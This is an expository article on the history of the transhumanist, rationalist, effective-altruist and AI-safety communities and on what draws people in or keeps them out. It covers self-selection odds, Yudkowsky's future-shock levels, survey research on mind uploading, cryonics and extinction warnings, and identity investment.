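# Who Joins the Transhumanist and AI-Safety Communities, and What Keeps Others Out

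## The communities and how selection works

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits of lifespan, body and mind. Its modern supporters began to organise in the late 1980s, and some later founded the first organisations devoted to AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The transhumanist and AI-safety communities both overlap with the rationalist community, which centres on the forum LessWrong and related blogs and meetups. They also overlap with effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good.

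The members of these groups are far from a random sample of the public, or even of computer scientists. This is partly because of self-selection, people's own choice to join or stay away. Organisations also have personnel filters, criteria and practices that admit some candidates and exclude others, whether on purpose or not. Because the groups recruited from one another as well, this section covers their history first.

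### From the Extropians to the AI-safety field

Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute ran conferences, but its mailing list probably mattered more, because many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. The early Extropians leaned libertarian and expected technology to do a great deal of good. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a browsable archive, repeats Wikipedia's list of notable members, which includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI. At least one of these four was involved in most of the groups that followed.

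In early 1998, Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA, now Humanity+). They wanted a common organisation for transhumanists of all political views, with more academic respectability than the Extropians had. By 2005, the WTA had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

Yudkowsky instead sought a smaller, more committed group. In April 1999 he split a restricted list off from the Extropians for people who wanted to hasten the Singularity, meaning the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. A more lasting list, SL4, followed; the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how radical a technology a person can consider calmly. On 27 July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence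 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The founders meant to speed up AI, but Yudkowsky came to think that superintelligent AI would be dangerous by default, and from 2005 the institute's staff concentrated on the risks. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky did all this without breaking with the Extropians. SL4's chat room ran on the same machine as the Extropy Institute's, and according to the SL4 website there was "considerable overlap" between the people in them.

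Bostrom took the same interests into a university in 2005, when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford with money from the entrepreneur James Martin. One of his first hires, Anders Sandberg, was a fellow Extropian, as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), FHI began with a director and three salaried researchers, and focused at first on the ethics of human enhancement. After about 2010 the staff turned mainly to AI and to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. FHI peaked at around 40 staff just before the pandemic and closed in April 2024, after years of friction with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

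LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, an FHI blog that opened in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and Hanson as its main writers. In February 2009, Yudkowsky's posts there became the seed material for the new forum. Some of its first users came from SL4, according to a history page on the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research. LessWrong's history page describes Yudkowsky's frustration with how people on SL4 reasoned and his failed attempts to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. He tried working on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought future AI-safety researchers would need. LessWrong was therefore partly meant, from the start, to train people for a field that barely existed. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a member for more than twenty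 years remembers being so bad at one piece of Bayesian reasoning that Yudkowsky wrote a whole guide to the theorem.

Effective altruism has partly separate origins. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed it from ideas in ethics and economics. In a key early paper on global health, Ord argued that some programmes in poor countries did many times more good per pound than others. But he was also a senior researcher at FHI. According to Sandberg, effective altruists took up FHI's concern with existential risk, while FHI's researchers began to choose topics by where they could make the most difference. Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics, came out of this exchange.

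The meaning of these links is disputed. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls EA a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". On this account, Bostrom and others created the WTA and FHI to get away from the Extropians' image, and longtermism later advanced the old agenda under a humanitarian justification. Participants themselves report the overlap in people and topics. A deliberate disguise is much harder to establish, and it would not explain why someone joined EA to fund malaria nets. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, by contrast, is a first-person account by a longtime Extropian and SL4 member who saw little personal appeal in EA until effective altruists took up AI safety. EA seems to have brought together two groups of recruits who joined for different reasons.

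By 2026 AI safety had become a profession. It had roughly 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from roughly 400 in 2022. A little over half of the 2025 workers did technical work, much of it alignment research, or research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. According to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), people now pursue the institute's once marginal topics at leading AI labs, government agencies, nonprofits and academic centres. Jan Leike, for example, spent time at FHI, later headed alignment at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. FHI's governance team left Oxford in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Most people now in the field would probably not call themselves transhumanists.

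### Hearing, joining, being hired, leaving

The founders of each new group in this line recruited many of their first members from an older one, a pool that earlier choices had already narrowed. Within any one group, selection happens at four points: whether people hear of the ideas, whether they choose to join, whether they get hired, and whether they stay.

For years, only a narrow group of people was likely to hear about these communities. The long-time member quoted above probably found the Extropians through Slashdot, a technology news site, and is "pretty sure nanobots or cryonics were involved" (cryonics is the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival). This narrow reach was partly deliberate. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed presenting the full idea to internet tycoons and programmers, and a version of it to other technophiles, from science-fiction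 fans to readers of *Wired*. He thought that addressing only these audiences might be the best use of resources in the short term, though he expected everyone else to find out eventually. Invitations between groups also tended to reach similar people. In 2010, Dai's *everything-list and the Singularity* invited members of one discussion list to join LessWrong, which introduced the forum to people already used to arguing about such topics online.

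Joining is mostly self-selection, but the groups also set conditions. Dai warned that LessWrong expected newcomers to know Bayesian reasoning and the research on cognitive biases before they posted. The restricted list of 1999 had an entrance test. Announcing it in *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) reserved the right to approve every subscriber. He asked strangers for an intended first post, a link showing why he should beg them to join, or details such as the names of known Singularitarians or Extropians who could vouch for them. Vouching favours people who already know members. He said the standards would follow supply and demand. Because the pool had plenty of intelligence but little money, he would relax the requirement of dedication enough to admit "any random millionaire" with a passing interest.

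Employers then hire only some of the people who are interested, and their criteria need not match anyone's reasons for joining. Bostrom told Ough that he wanted "brainpower especially", along with a willingness to work where no settled method existed. But candidates also had to satisfy academics from outside FHI, who sat on the appointment panels and had rather different preferences. Sandberg writes that the need for output these academics could understand constrained some of the early research hires.

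Attrition, the departure of people who had joined, is easy to overlook because counts of current members omit those who have left. People may also leave for reasons unrelated to the ideas. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and the institute then lost lead researchers and what Sandberg calls a "promising and diverse cohort of junior researchers". The staff therefore changed between 2019 and 2023 without any change in whom the ideas attracted.

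### How the odds multiply

A made-up example shows how strong the combined effect can be. Suppose 1% of a population of ten million have some trait, such as a lifelong taste for science fiction about the far future. One in 1,000 people with the trait join a community, compared with one in 100,000 people without it. An organisation then hires 30% of the members with the trait and 10% of those without it. After five years, 80% of the staff with the trait remain, but only 40% of the rest.

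| Group | With the trait | Without it | Share with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100,000 | 9,900,000 | 1% |
| Members | 100 | 99 | about 50% |
| Staff hired | 30 | 10 | about 75% |
| Staff after five years | 24 | 4 | about 86% |

The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the number of people with the trait divided by the number without it. The population starts at 1 to 99. Joining favours the trait a hundredfold, which gives 100 to 99. Hiring favours it three to one, which gives 300 to 99, and the difference in staying doubles that to 600 to 99. In general:

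final odds = starting odds × hearing ratio × joining ratio × hiring ratio × staying ratio

Each ratio is the rate at which people with the trait pass that point, divided by the rate for people without it, counting only those who got that far. The rule holds because a pass rate multiplies the number of people on each side, so the odds change by the ratio of the two rates. (In the table, the hundredfold step from population to members covers hearing and joining together.)

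This regularity is hard to see in percentages. A threefold preference moves a group from 50% to 75%, but from 1% only to about 3%, and from 90% to about 96%. The rule also means that no single point has to be strict for the overall effect to be large. If people with the trait were three times as likely to pass at each of the four points, the ratios would multiply to 81, and their share would rise from 1% to 45%. A ratio below one lowers the share. If the organisation in the example had preferred people without the trait by three to one, 25% of its staff would have had the trait, compared with half the members of the community.

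The calculation assumes that the trait stays fixed. This is reasonable for year of birth but much less so for a belief, which members may pick up from one another after joining. It also assumes that people enter AI safety jobs only through these communities, but employers can hire people who never belonged to any of them, and separate ratios apply to those people.

### What the make-up of a group leaves open

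If half the members have a trait that 1% of the public has, people with the trait were about a hundred times as likely to hear of the community and join it as people without it. These figures don't show how much of that difference arose in hearing and how much in joining, which matters a good deal in practice.

Two different selection processes could produce the same membership. In the first, one person in ten hears of the ideas, with or without the trait. Of those who hear, 1 in 100 trait-holders join, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the others. The community ends up with 100 members who have the trait and 99 who do not, and nearly all of the roughly 990,000 people without the trait who heard the ideas did not join. In the second, one trait-holder in ten hears of the ideas but only one in a thousand of everybody else, and 1 in 100 of those who hear join, whether or not they have the trait.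 The result is again 100 and 99, but fewer than 10,000 people without the trait ever heard the ideas.

A publicity campaign that reached one in ten people of every kind would therefore not change the make-up of the first community. In the second, if newcomers joined at the old rate, it would bring in about 9,900 members without the trait, and the share of members with the trait would fall to 1%. A one-sided staff can likewise have different causes: a one-sided employer, an even-handed employer with one-sided applicants, or a workplace that one kind of person tends to leave. To tell such causes apart, a researcher needs to count applicants as well as hires, people who left as well as those who stayed, and people who heard about a community and declined to join as well as those who joined.

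Surveys of members leave out the people who never joined. In the example, a taste for far-future science fiction makes joining a hundred times likelier, yet 99,900 of the 100,000 people who have it never join. A survey of members misses all of them, so it could easily leave the impression that the taste turns people into transhumanists. Members also can't reliably report why others did not join. They know, or think they know, why they themselves joined, and they may remember a few friends who were not interested.

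Most surveys of these communities also rely on convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to reach and chose to answer, so nobody knows how well the respondents represent the rest. Answering is another point of selection, and the ratio of response rates between members with and without a given trait is usually unknown. If half the community has the trait and those members are twice as likely to answer, two-thirds of respondents will have it. Collecting more answers in the same way does not correct this, because the ratio stays the same.

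## Future shock: are the ideas too strange for most people?

A common explanation for who joins these communities is that nearly everyone else finds their ideas too strange. People hearing of mind uploading or superintelligence for the first time may react with distress or disbelief and not look into it further. Transhumanists call this reaction future shock, a term they took from the writer Alvin Toffler.

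Toffler's 1970 book *Future Shock* sold at least six million copies, according to Gioia's *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*. Toffler used "future shock" to mean the stress and disorientation people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. In a passage from *Beyond future shock* (2012), Ayesha and Parag Khanna say his main insight was that the pace of change had become as important as its content. Yudkowsky used the term more narrowly. He was interested in how a person reacts to a single idea, often about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

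### The shock-level scale

In a 1999 essay, *Future Shock Levels*, Yudkowsky sorted technologies into five levels and guessed who was comfortable with each.

| Level | Example technologies | Who is comfortable there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Technology already in everyday use | The average person, journalists, politicians |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to 100 | Programmers, scientists, early adopters |
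| 2 | Medical immortality, interplanetary exploration, major genetic engineering | The average science-fiction fan |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-equivalent AI, mind uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| 4 | The Singularity, minds far beyond human intelligence, the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians and few others |

His practical rule was that it is hard to introduce people to an idea more than one level above their own. Someone who still worries about virtual reality can safely hear about medical immortality, but an explanation of nanotechnology or uploading would frighten them, even if they believed it.

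In a mailing-list reply, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that the scale was meant to measure "what you could take in stride, not what you knew about", but that nearly everyone was using it to measure what fascinated people. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, told its readers they could identify their own level as the one where lower levels seem boring and higher ones look flaky. It also suggested that careful wording could move people up the scale.

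The theory predicts that transhumanist groups will recruit mainly from science-fiction fans and technophiles, and that the most radical groups will recruit from existing transhumanists. An average person starts three levels below mind uploading and four below the Singularity, so a first encounter with either should go badly, whereas a science-fiction fan is only one level below transhumanism. People from the Extropians' circle founded SL4, as the theory would predict, but a simpler explanation is that people invite their friends.

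The scale has some weaknesses as a scientific theory. It has no standard questionnaire, and an observer who infers someone's level from their reaction to an idea can't then use that level to explain the reaction. Gizmodo's *How can you tell if you are suffering from future shock* remarks that no psychologists or sociologists study future shock as such. The scale also doesn't measure whether people believe an idea. A former Singularitarian, commenting on the LessWrong post *Shock levels are point estimates*, was happy to discuss any scenario, however wild, without expecting it to happen. An AI researcher can also reject an argument about superintelligence on technical grounds without being shocked by it.

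Presentation may matter as much as content. Gwern's *Weirdness points* compares Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who wrote about many of the same ideas. People mocked Yudkowsky in plays and videos but left Bostrom alone. If the ideas alone caused the shock, the two should have had a more similar reception. Gwern suggests that an unfamiliar vocabulary or style does more damage when the idea is already unfamiliar.

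### Reactions to mind uploading

Mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer, is a good test case because it is at level 3. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) studied reactions to it among 952 people in the United States and Finland. Participants read a story about a scientist who puts tiny machines into his body. The machines replace his neurons one by one and copy their functions to a computer. His body then falls limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated how moral, acceptable or irresponsible his actions were on seven-point scales.

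Laakasuo and colleagues also measured several traits, including purity norms (a person's tendency to judge actions by standards such as decency and chastity) and sexual disgust (how disgusting a person finds things like overhearing strangers have sex). The table shows how approval changed with a one-point increase in each trait, holding the other traits in the model constant. A dash means the model did not include the trait.

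| Study | Participants | Science-fiction familiarity | Purity norms | Sexual disgust | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 268 US online workers | +0.10 | −0.25 | – | 20% |
| Study 1 | 160 Finnish library visitors | +0.24 | −0.27 | – | 31% |
| Study 2 | 221 Finnish library visitors | +0.29 | −0.27 | −0.20 | 32% |
| Study 3 | 303 Finnish students, online | +0.21 | −0.14 | −0.17 | 9% |

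The science-fiction result fits the theory well. The model predicts a difference in approval of 0.6 to 1.7 points, depending on the study, between people with the lowest and highest possible familiarity scores. But this is a correlation, so science fiction may make people calmer about uploading, or people who already like such ideas may read more of it. *The shallow of your smile*, a study of 303 people, found that familiarity also predicted acceptance of voice-altering technology, but the effect was tiny. The theory would predict roughly this for a much less radical technology, although the two studies used different scales.

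The disgust results fit less well, because nothing in Yudkowsky's scale suggests that attitudes to sex should matter. Fear of infection doesn't explain them, since sensitivity to germs and disease did not predict condemnation in these studies. Laakasuo said in PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021) that his group had repeated the sexual-disgust result "over and over again" and still could not explain it. The story itself did not especially disgust participants, whose average disgust ratings were between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 7.

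Because users of the rationalist forum LessWrong often discuss uploading, Laakasuo and colleagues checked in their pilot whether people who enjoy analytical thinking approved of it more. They did, but the link disappeared once the model included purity norms. So low concern with purity, rather than enjoyment of analytical thinking, may distinguish people who approve. This was a single exploratory analysis of how people described their own thinking, and it did not measure how well they reasoned.

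The experimental parts of Laakasuo and colleagues' research found no statistically significant effects on approval. Study 1 randomly varied whether the scientist's mind was uploaded to a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. Study 2 varied whether his heart kept beating and whether the story described how he felt afterwards. If strangeness drove condemnation, people should arguably have disapproved more of the chimpanzee version. But Study 1 had only about 40 people per version, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Every version also involved uploading, so the experiments never compared a level 3 technology with one from a lower level.

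*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021), a larger study, tested whether antisocial traits predict approval. It gave a similar story to 1,007 English speakers recruited online. The researchers had registered in advance their expectation that psychopathy would predict approval, because some AI-safety writers worried that ruthless people would be the first to want uploading. That link did not hold up once they revised the model. They then tried Machiavellianism, a tendency towards calculated manipulation, and found a link that held in several versions of the model. This finding is therefore exploratory, although the abstract gives the impression that it came from the registered analysis.

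The correlation between Machiavellianism and approval of uploading was 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. Sexual disgust (−0.32) and willingness to sacrifice one person to save several (0.26) were better predictors. PsyPost's *Dark personality traits linked to a greater desire to enhance oneself* describes a separate study that also linked traits like Machiavellianism to greater willingness to use enhancement technologies. These findings don't show that transhumanists are manipulative. Neither sample consisted of transhumanists, and a weak correlation among ordinary volunteers is compatible with most supporters of uploading having unremarkable personalities.

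For the theory of future shock, the average level of approval matters more than these correlations. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) analysed further answers from the same 1,007 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.58 among people who believed that nothing survives death, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among believers in an afterlife. All three averages are close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Yet the theory implies that the story, adapted from one of Yudkowsky's own descriptions of uploading, should have been three levels too high for an average reader.

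The theory has a few possible defenses. People who volunteer for online studies are probably more curious than average. Approving of a fictional scientist's choice is different from feeling calm about uploading, let alone wanting it. And after decades of films about digital minds, the average person may no longer be at level 0. But if ordinary people can now read about uploading and give it a neutral rating, fright is probably not the main reason so few of them become transhumanists.

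### Cryonics: accepting an idea and acting on it

Some ideas, such as cryonics, require people to do more than listen calmly. A person who wants cryonics has to sign a contract, pay for it and tell their family, so researchers can compare how people feel about the idea with what they do.

LessWrong is about as receptive an audience as cryonics could have, since both Yudkowsky and Hanson publicly advocated it. In the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*, 47 of 2,565 respondents had signed up or were finishing the paperwork. That is about 1.8%, roughly 50,000 times the rate in the world population, but still a very small minority of a group that had mostly had plenty of time to get used to the idea. Of those who answered a question about the site's faults, 14% named its interest in cryonics as a major frustration.

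Future shock can't explain much of the gap between the 1.8% who had signed up for cryonics and everyone else on LessWrong, and doubt about revival probably explains more. Respondents who had signed up or were considering it thought revival was more likely than the others did. People who worked with computers were more interested than people who worked in biology or neuroscience, who might know more about what freezing does to tissue. Cost and procrastination could matter too. The 50,000-fold figure may reflect cryonicists being drawn to LessWrong, or members signing up after reading about cryonics there.

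Family opposition is another obstacle. Cryonicists speak of a "hostile wife phenomenon", in which a partner strongly objects to someone's plan to be frozen. *Until Cryonics Do Us Part*, a 2010 article by Kerry Howley in *The New York Times Magazine*, describes such a conflict between Hanson and his wife, a hospice worker. In such cases the partner has known about the idea for years, so the objection can't be simple surprise. The partner may instead dislike what the plan implies about death, money or the marriage. However, these reports come from couples whose conflicts were notable enough to write about, so they don't show how common the hostility is.

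### People who have not heard the ideas

A simpler explanation for the communities' small size is that most people have never heard of them. *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA* (Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis, 2022) reports a survey of 938 students at New York University. About 41% said they had heard of effective altruism, but only 7.4% of the whole sample clearly knew what it was when asked to explain it.

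The students then read a one-page introduction to EA. A quarter strongly agreed with it (6 or 7 out of 7). Caviola and colleagues classed 8.8% as especially sympathetic, meaning they agreed, wanted to learn more, and scored highly on two traits that seem to predict involvement in EA. Only 14.5% of these sympathetic students had already known about EA. The sympathetic students who hadn't were 7.5% of the sample, which would be about 3,800 students across the university.

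These figures also give a rough value for the hearing ratio described in the previous section. About 6.7% of students who were not especially sympathetic knew what EA was, so sympathetic students were about twice as likely to have heard of it. The ratio is small, and part of it may be due to students becoming sympathetic because they had heard of EA.

Much of the narrowing seems to happen after people hear about EA. Caviola and colleagues estimated that about 175 past and present members of the university's EA group were still enrolled, or roughly 0.3% of students. If 7.4% of students knew what EA was, only about one in twenty of them had ever joined the group. Yet three-quarters of the students who knew about EA agreed with it at least slightly, so neither ignorance nor shock explains why most of those students stayed away.

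The students' behaviour suggests a lack of motivation. In the survey, 63% said they could imagine giving a tenth of their income to the most effective charities, a figure that Caviola and colleagues call completely implausible. About 27% said they wanted to sign up for an EA newsletter. When the survey later showed them the link, 2.3% of the whole sample clicked it, and at most two students subscribed.

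The survey is also a weak test of strangeness, because its introduction to EA focused on basic principles and general approaches. A student could agree that charity should be effective without believing that future AI could kill everyone. The wider public has had even less exposure to the movement than these students. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, an American survey, found that 2.1% of respondents said they had heard of MacAskill and 1.3% said they had heard of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers did not check whether people really recognised the names.

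### Reactions to warnings of extinction

Caviola and colleagues also gave the students a short text on existential risk that mentioned Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of human extinction this century. Afterwards, 51% of students put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Almost half of that group, about a quarter of all the students, still did not consider reducing existential risk a global priority, though most people in AI safety would draw that conclusion from such an estimate. Some of them had probably just repeated a figure close to the one they had read. Even so, they do not seem to have found the idea too shocking to consider.

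Surveys of the general public show something similar for AI. In mid-2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next century, without giving them a list. Only 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. In a 2023 YouGov poll that did offer a list, about 17% chose AI. To explain the difference, Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find AI extinction plausible only once someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. The second explanation would be a social version of future shock, in which people are calm about the idea themselves but expect that others won't be.

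Many people also give human extinction from AI a substantial probability when a survey asks for one. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance of this happening by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%. Such estimates may be little more than guesses, but they make it hard to argue that most people reject the idea outright.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked what would move people to act. In October 2025, they tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants repeatedly saw sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

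Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, explain the result partly by a tendency to avoid reminders of death. They add that people underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they haven't experienced. They conclude that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings of extinction. They also think that people already in AI safety are unusually able to face such messages and remain effective. If so, warnings of extinction would tend to attract people who tolerate thoughts about death unusually well.

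The experiment can't support a conclusion that strong. In a forced ranking, one theme has to come last even if people find all six persuasive. The test did not measure whether participants believed the messages or felt afraid, and it included no members of the AI-safety community for comparison. Other polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite found about 60% of people concerned about losing control of AI, which would be odd if most people could not engage with the subject. People may instead care more about dangers close to their own lives, which would explain the ranking at least as well.

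The fear of death could draw someone towards transhumanism but put them off AI safety, because uploading offers an escape from death and a warning about AI contains only the threat. In Study 2 of the uploading research, people who were more anxious about death tended to approve of uploading more, although the link was small and disappeared when the model included sexual disgust.

### Has familiarity with AI lowered the barrier?

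Yudkowsky's theory implies that a person's level can rise, and some members say theirs did. The AI-safety researcher Kaj Sotala, for example, has written about getting over future shock. If exposure also raises the public's level, the spread of AI since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 should have raised it a lot. People now talk with machines that would have looked close to level 3 in 1999, so a warning about superintelligence should seem much less strange to them than it did to an office worker then.

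There is little sign that this has made people more worried about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues reviewed polls up to late 2025 and found that concern about losing control of AI had held steady. Some polls showed growing worry about specific harms such as job losses and deepfakes, while others suggested that concern about AI had declined. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent scientists signed a statement on the subject in 2023. The British figures of 17% in 2023 and 9% in 2024 don't show a decline, because only the first survey gave people a list.

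Steady concern has at least two explanations. Shock may never have been the main barrier, in which case removing it would change little. Or getting used to chatbots may not make superintelligence seem less strange, and might even make AI seem too ordinary to be dangerous. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask similar groups of people the same questions over time, and to record separately how alarming and how likely they find the idea.

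Differences by age weakly support Yudkowsky's theory. In the message test, existential risk was the worst or second-worst of six themes for most groups, but it came fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds, who have grown up with more of this technology. Even among them, three more familiar worries did better.

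## Identity: first-person accounts of joining, resisting and leaving

A person who finds an idea familiar, and even plausible, may still have a lot to lose by accepting it. An AI researcher who decides that advanced AI could kill everyone has to ask whether their own work has done harm. An AI-safety researcher who decides that it couldn't may have to give up a job, a reputation and some friends. Both have an identity investment, meaning that part of their self-image, career or social standing depends on holding or rejecting a belief. The larger the investment, the harder it is to accept evidence against the belief. Identity investment could therefore discourage outsiders from joining these communities and members from leaving.

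### How a belief becomes hard to give up

In *Keep Your Identity Small* (2009), the programmer and investor Paul Graham wrote that arguments about religion and politics rarely get anywhere because people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity. Programmers argue just as badly about programming languages when they think of themselves as users of a particular one. He advised people to let as few things as possible into their identity: "The more labels you have for yourself, the dumber they make you." He thought "scientist" might be an exception, because the label commits someone only to following the evidence. Rationalists and effective altruists could claim the same exception, because both names describe a method, although many members also share conclusions. The exception is harder to claim for "transhumanist", because the label implies a view about technology.

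Graham didn't explain how a belief becomes part of someone's identity. *Cached Selves*, a LessWrong post by Salamon and Rayhawk from the same year, suggested that people build a self-image from what they remember saying and doing, so someone who makes small remarks to please a group may later conclude that they must agree with it. Salamon and Rayhawk applied this to their own circle, arguing that a person who speaks for a cause, even a "rationalist" one, will tend to drift towards what their allies want to hear. One possible remedy they gave was to compensate deliberately, for example by distrusting one's "singularitarian impressions" after spending time with singularitarians.

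They relied on some famous experiments. In one, Freedman and Fraser sent a volunteer to ask homeowners to put a big, ugly road-safety sign in their yards. Only 19% agreed. Among homeowners who had accepted a three-inch version two weeks earlier, 76% agreed, and so did nearly half of those who had signed a petition to "keep America beautiful". In another, from 1959, Festinger and Carlsmith paid people to tell others that a boring task was interesting. Those paid $1 were more likely than those paid $20 to say later that they had enjoyed it, presumably because the small payment didn't give them enough of an excuse for lying.

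*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis et al., 2024) casts doubt on part of this. It reports a similar experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after the researchers stressed that they were free to refuse, and others did so with little choice. If people infer their beliefs from what they do freely, the first group should have changed its opinion more, but the difference was not significant. Both groups did move towards the position they had argued for, compared with people who wrote a neutral essay. Speaking for a cause may well change a person's beliefs, then, but possibly because they think of good arguments for it rather than because of their self-image.

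Kaplan, Gimbel and Harris (2016), in *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, tested something closer to Graham's claim. They showed 40 committed liberals eight political and eight non-political statements that each person strongly agreed with, such as "Abortion should be legal" and "Thomas Edison invented the light bulb". Participants rated their agreement on a seven-point scale before and after reading five counterarguments to each statement. Agreement fell by an average of 1.28 points for the non-political statements but only 0.31 for the political ones. About seven weeks later, it was still 0.75 and 0.20 points below its starting level, respectively.

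Identity would explain this fourfold difference, but so would the choice of statements. The political statements were about policy, while the others were largely factual, and a claim about Edison is easier to refute than a view on abortion. The participants had probably also heard most of the political counterarguments before.

A cleaner test changes how threatened people feel without changing the evidence. In experiments of this kind, *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments* found that people who identified strongly with a group were more likely than weak identifiers to post a negative comment about research that threatened it. The difference disappeared when participants first affirmed the value of the group. Affirming their own values reduced negative comments from both strong and weak identifiers. Posting a comment is not the same as holding a belief, but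 *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a 2025 review, cites evidence that people who affirm their values are also more willing to abandon false beliefs, including ones tied to their identity.

A rival explanation is that someone who rejects an argument may be relying on what they already know. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) had Americans judge arguments for and against human-caused warming. Some could think freely, while others had 28 seconds and had to keep a pattern of dots in mind. Thinking brought people's judgements closer to their own earlier beliefs about the climate, and party made no additional difference. If people had been reasoning to defend their party, those with time to think should have split further along party lines. Judging an argument by earlier beliefs can be rational, because a surprising claim may well come from an unreliable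 source. An AI researcher who has watched systems fail for thirty years has a similar reason to doubt a warning about superintelligence, whatever it would mean for their career.

### Sotala's cycle

None of these experiments involved transhumanism or AI risk, so the case for identity investment in these communities depends on first-person accounts. A single honest, accurate account can show that something happens, but even a large number of volunteered accounts can't show how often, because people tend not to publish dull or embarrassing stories. Honest accounts may also be inaccurate. *Alteration of Political Belief by Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* repeats a warning from earlier research that people don't realise how little insight they have into their own political thinking, and they may have just as little insight into why they became transhumanists.

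In 2009, Kaj Sotala described three phases of online transhumanism. In the first, excitement, a newcomer discovers life extension and superintelligent AI, joins mailing lists and perhaps a local chapter of the World Transhumanist Association, and tries to convert everyone they know. This phase usually lasts several years and involves hundreds of hours of reading. In the next, disillusionment, the person still agrees with the philosophy but notices that talking about the technologies doesn't bring them any closer, and that the same people keep debating whether an upload is "just a copy". They may also wonder why the view needs a name, since people who use mobile phones don't call themselves "cellphonists".

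In the last phase, reorientation, some people renounce transhumanism. Others decide that its goals require a different kind of effort, such as a technical education and a research career. Sotala put himself in the second group. Both groups tend to unsubscribe from the lists, so the number of departures doesn't show how many people gave up on the ideas and how many became too busy working on them.

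More than a decade later, Sotala explained why he had stopped calling himself a transhumanist or singularitarian. The identity had given him hope that nanotechnology would bring abundance, medicine would cure ageing and AI would solve the rest. But not much seemed to be happening, and he couldn't contribute much. He spent several years on AI strategy research, which he neither enjoyed nor felt very good at, and found it depressing to think all day about AI destroying everything he valued. He felt better once he decided to stop. Therapy and attention to his actual circumstances helped his anxiety more than waiting for AI to fix it had. He had also come to doubt that a person persists over time in any deep sense, which made death less frightening.

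Sotala, then, had invested emotionally in transhumanism, and he let go of it when it stopped being rewarding. His opinion of its ideals changed much less. He still thought many of them were good and was glad that people pursued them.

A commenter on Sotala's story saw a familiar and worrying pattern in it. Someone tries to work on AI alignment, fails and gives up, which may be the right decision. They then adopt whatever beliefs help their mental health and announce them to others. The commenter distinguished between giving up on contributing to transhumanism personally and giving up on it as a goal, and thought Sotala was rationalising when he did the latter.

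Sotala replied that an identity should describe what a person is and does. He identifies as Finnish because he is a Finnish citizen and has always lived in Finland. He also likes museums, but said that visiting them occasionally doesn't make him a "museum-ologist". Calling himself a transhumanist while doing nothing that set him apart from other people would have felt more like a rationalisation than dropping the label did.

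The commenter's theory predicts that Sotala's beliefs should have become more comforting, but mostly they did not. He still considered AI the most important thing in the near future, and now thought it more likely to lead to dystopia than utopia. His view of personal identity fits the theory better, because it relieved a fear. It is unclear from Sotala's account whether he adopted that view because he found the arguments convincing or because it brought relief.

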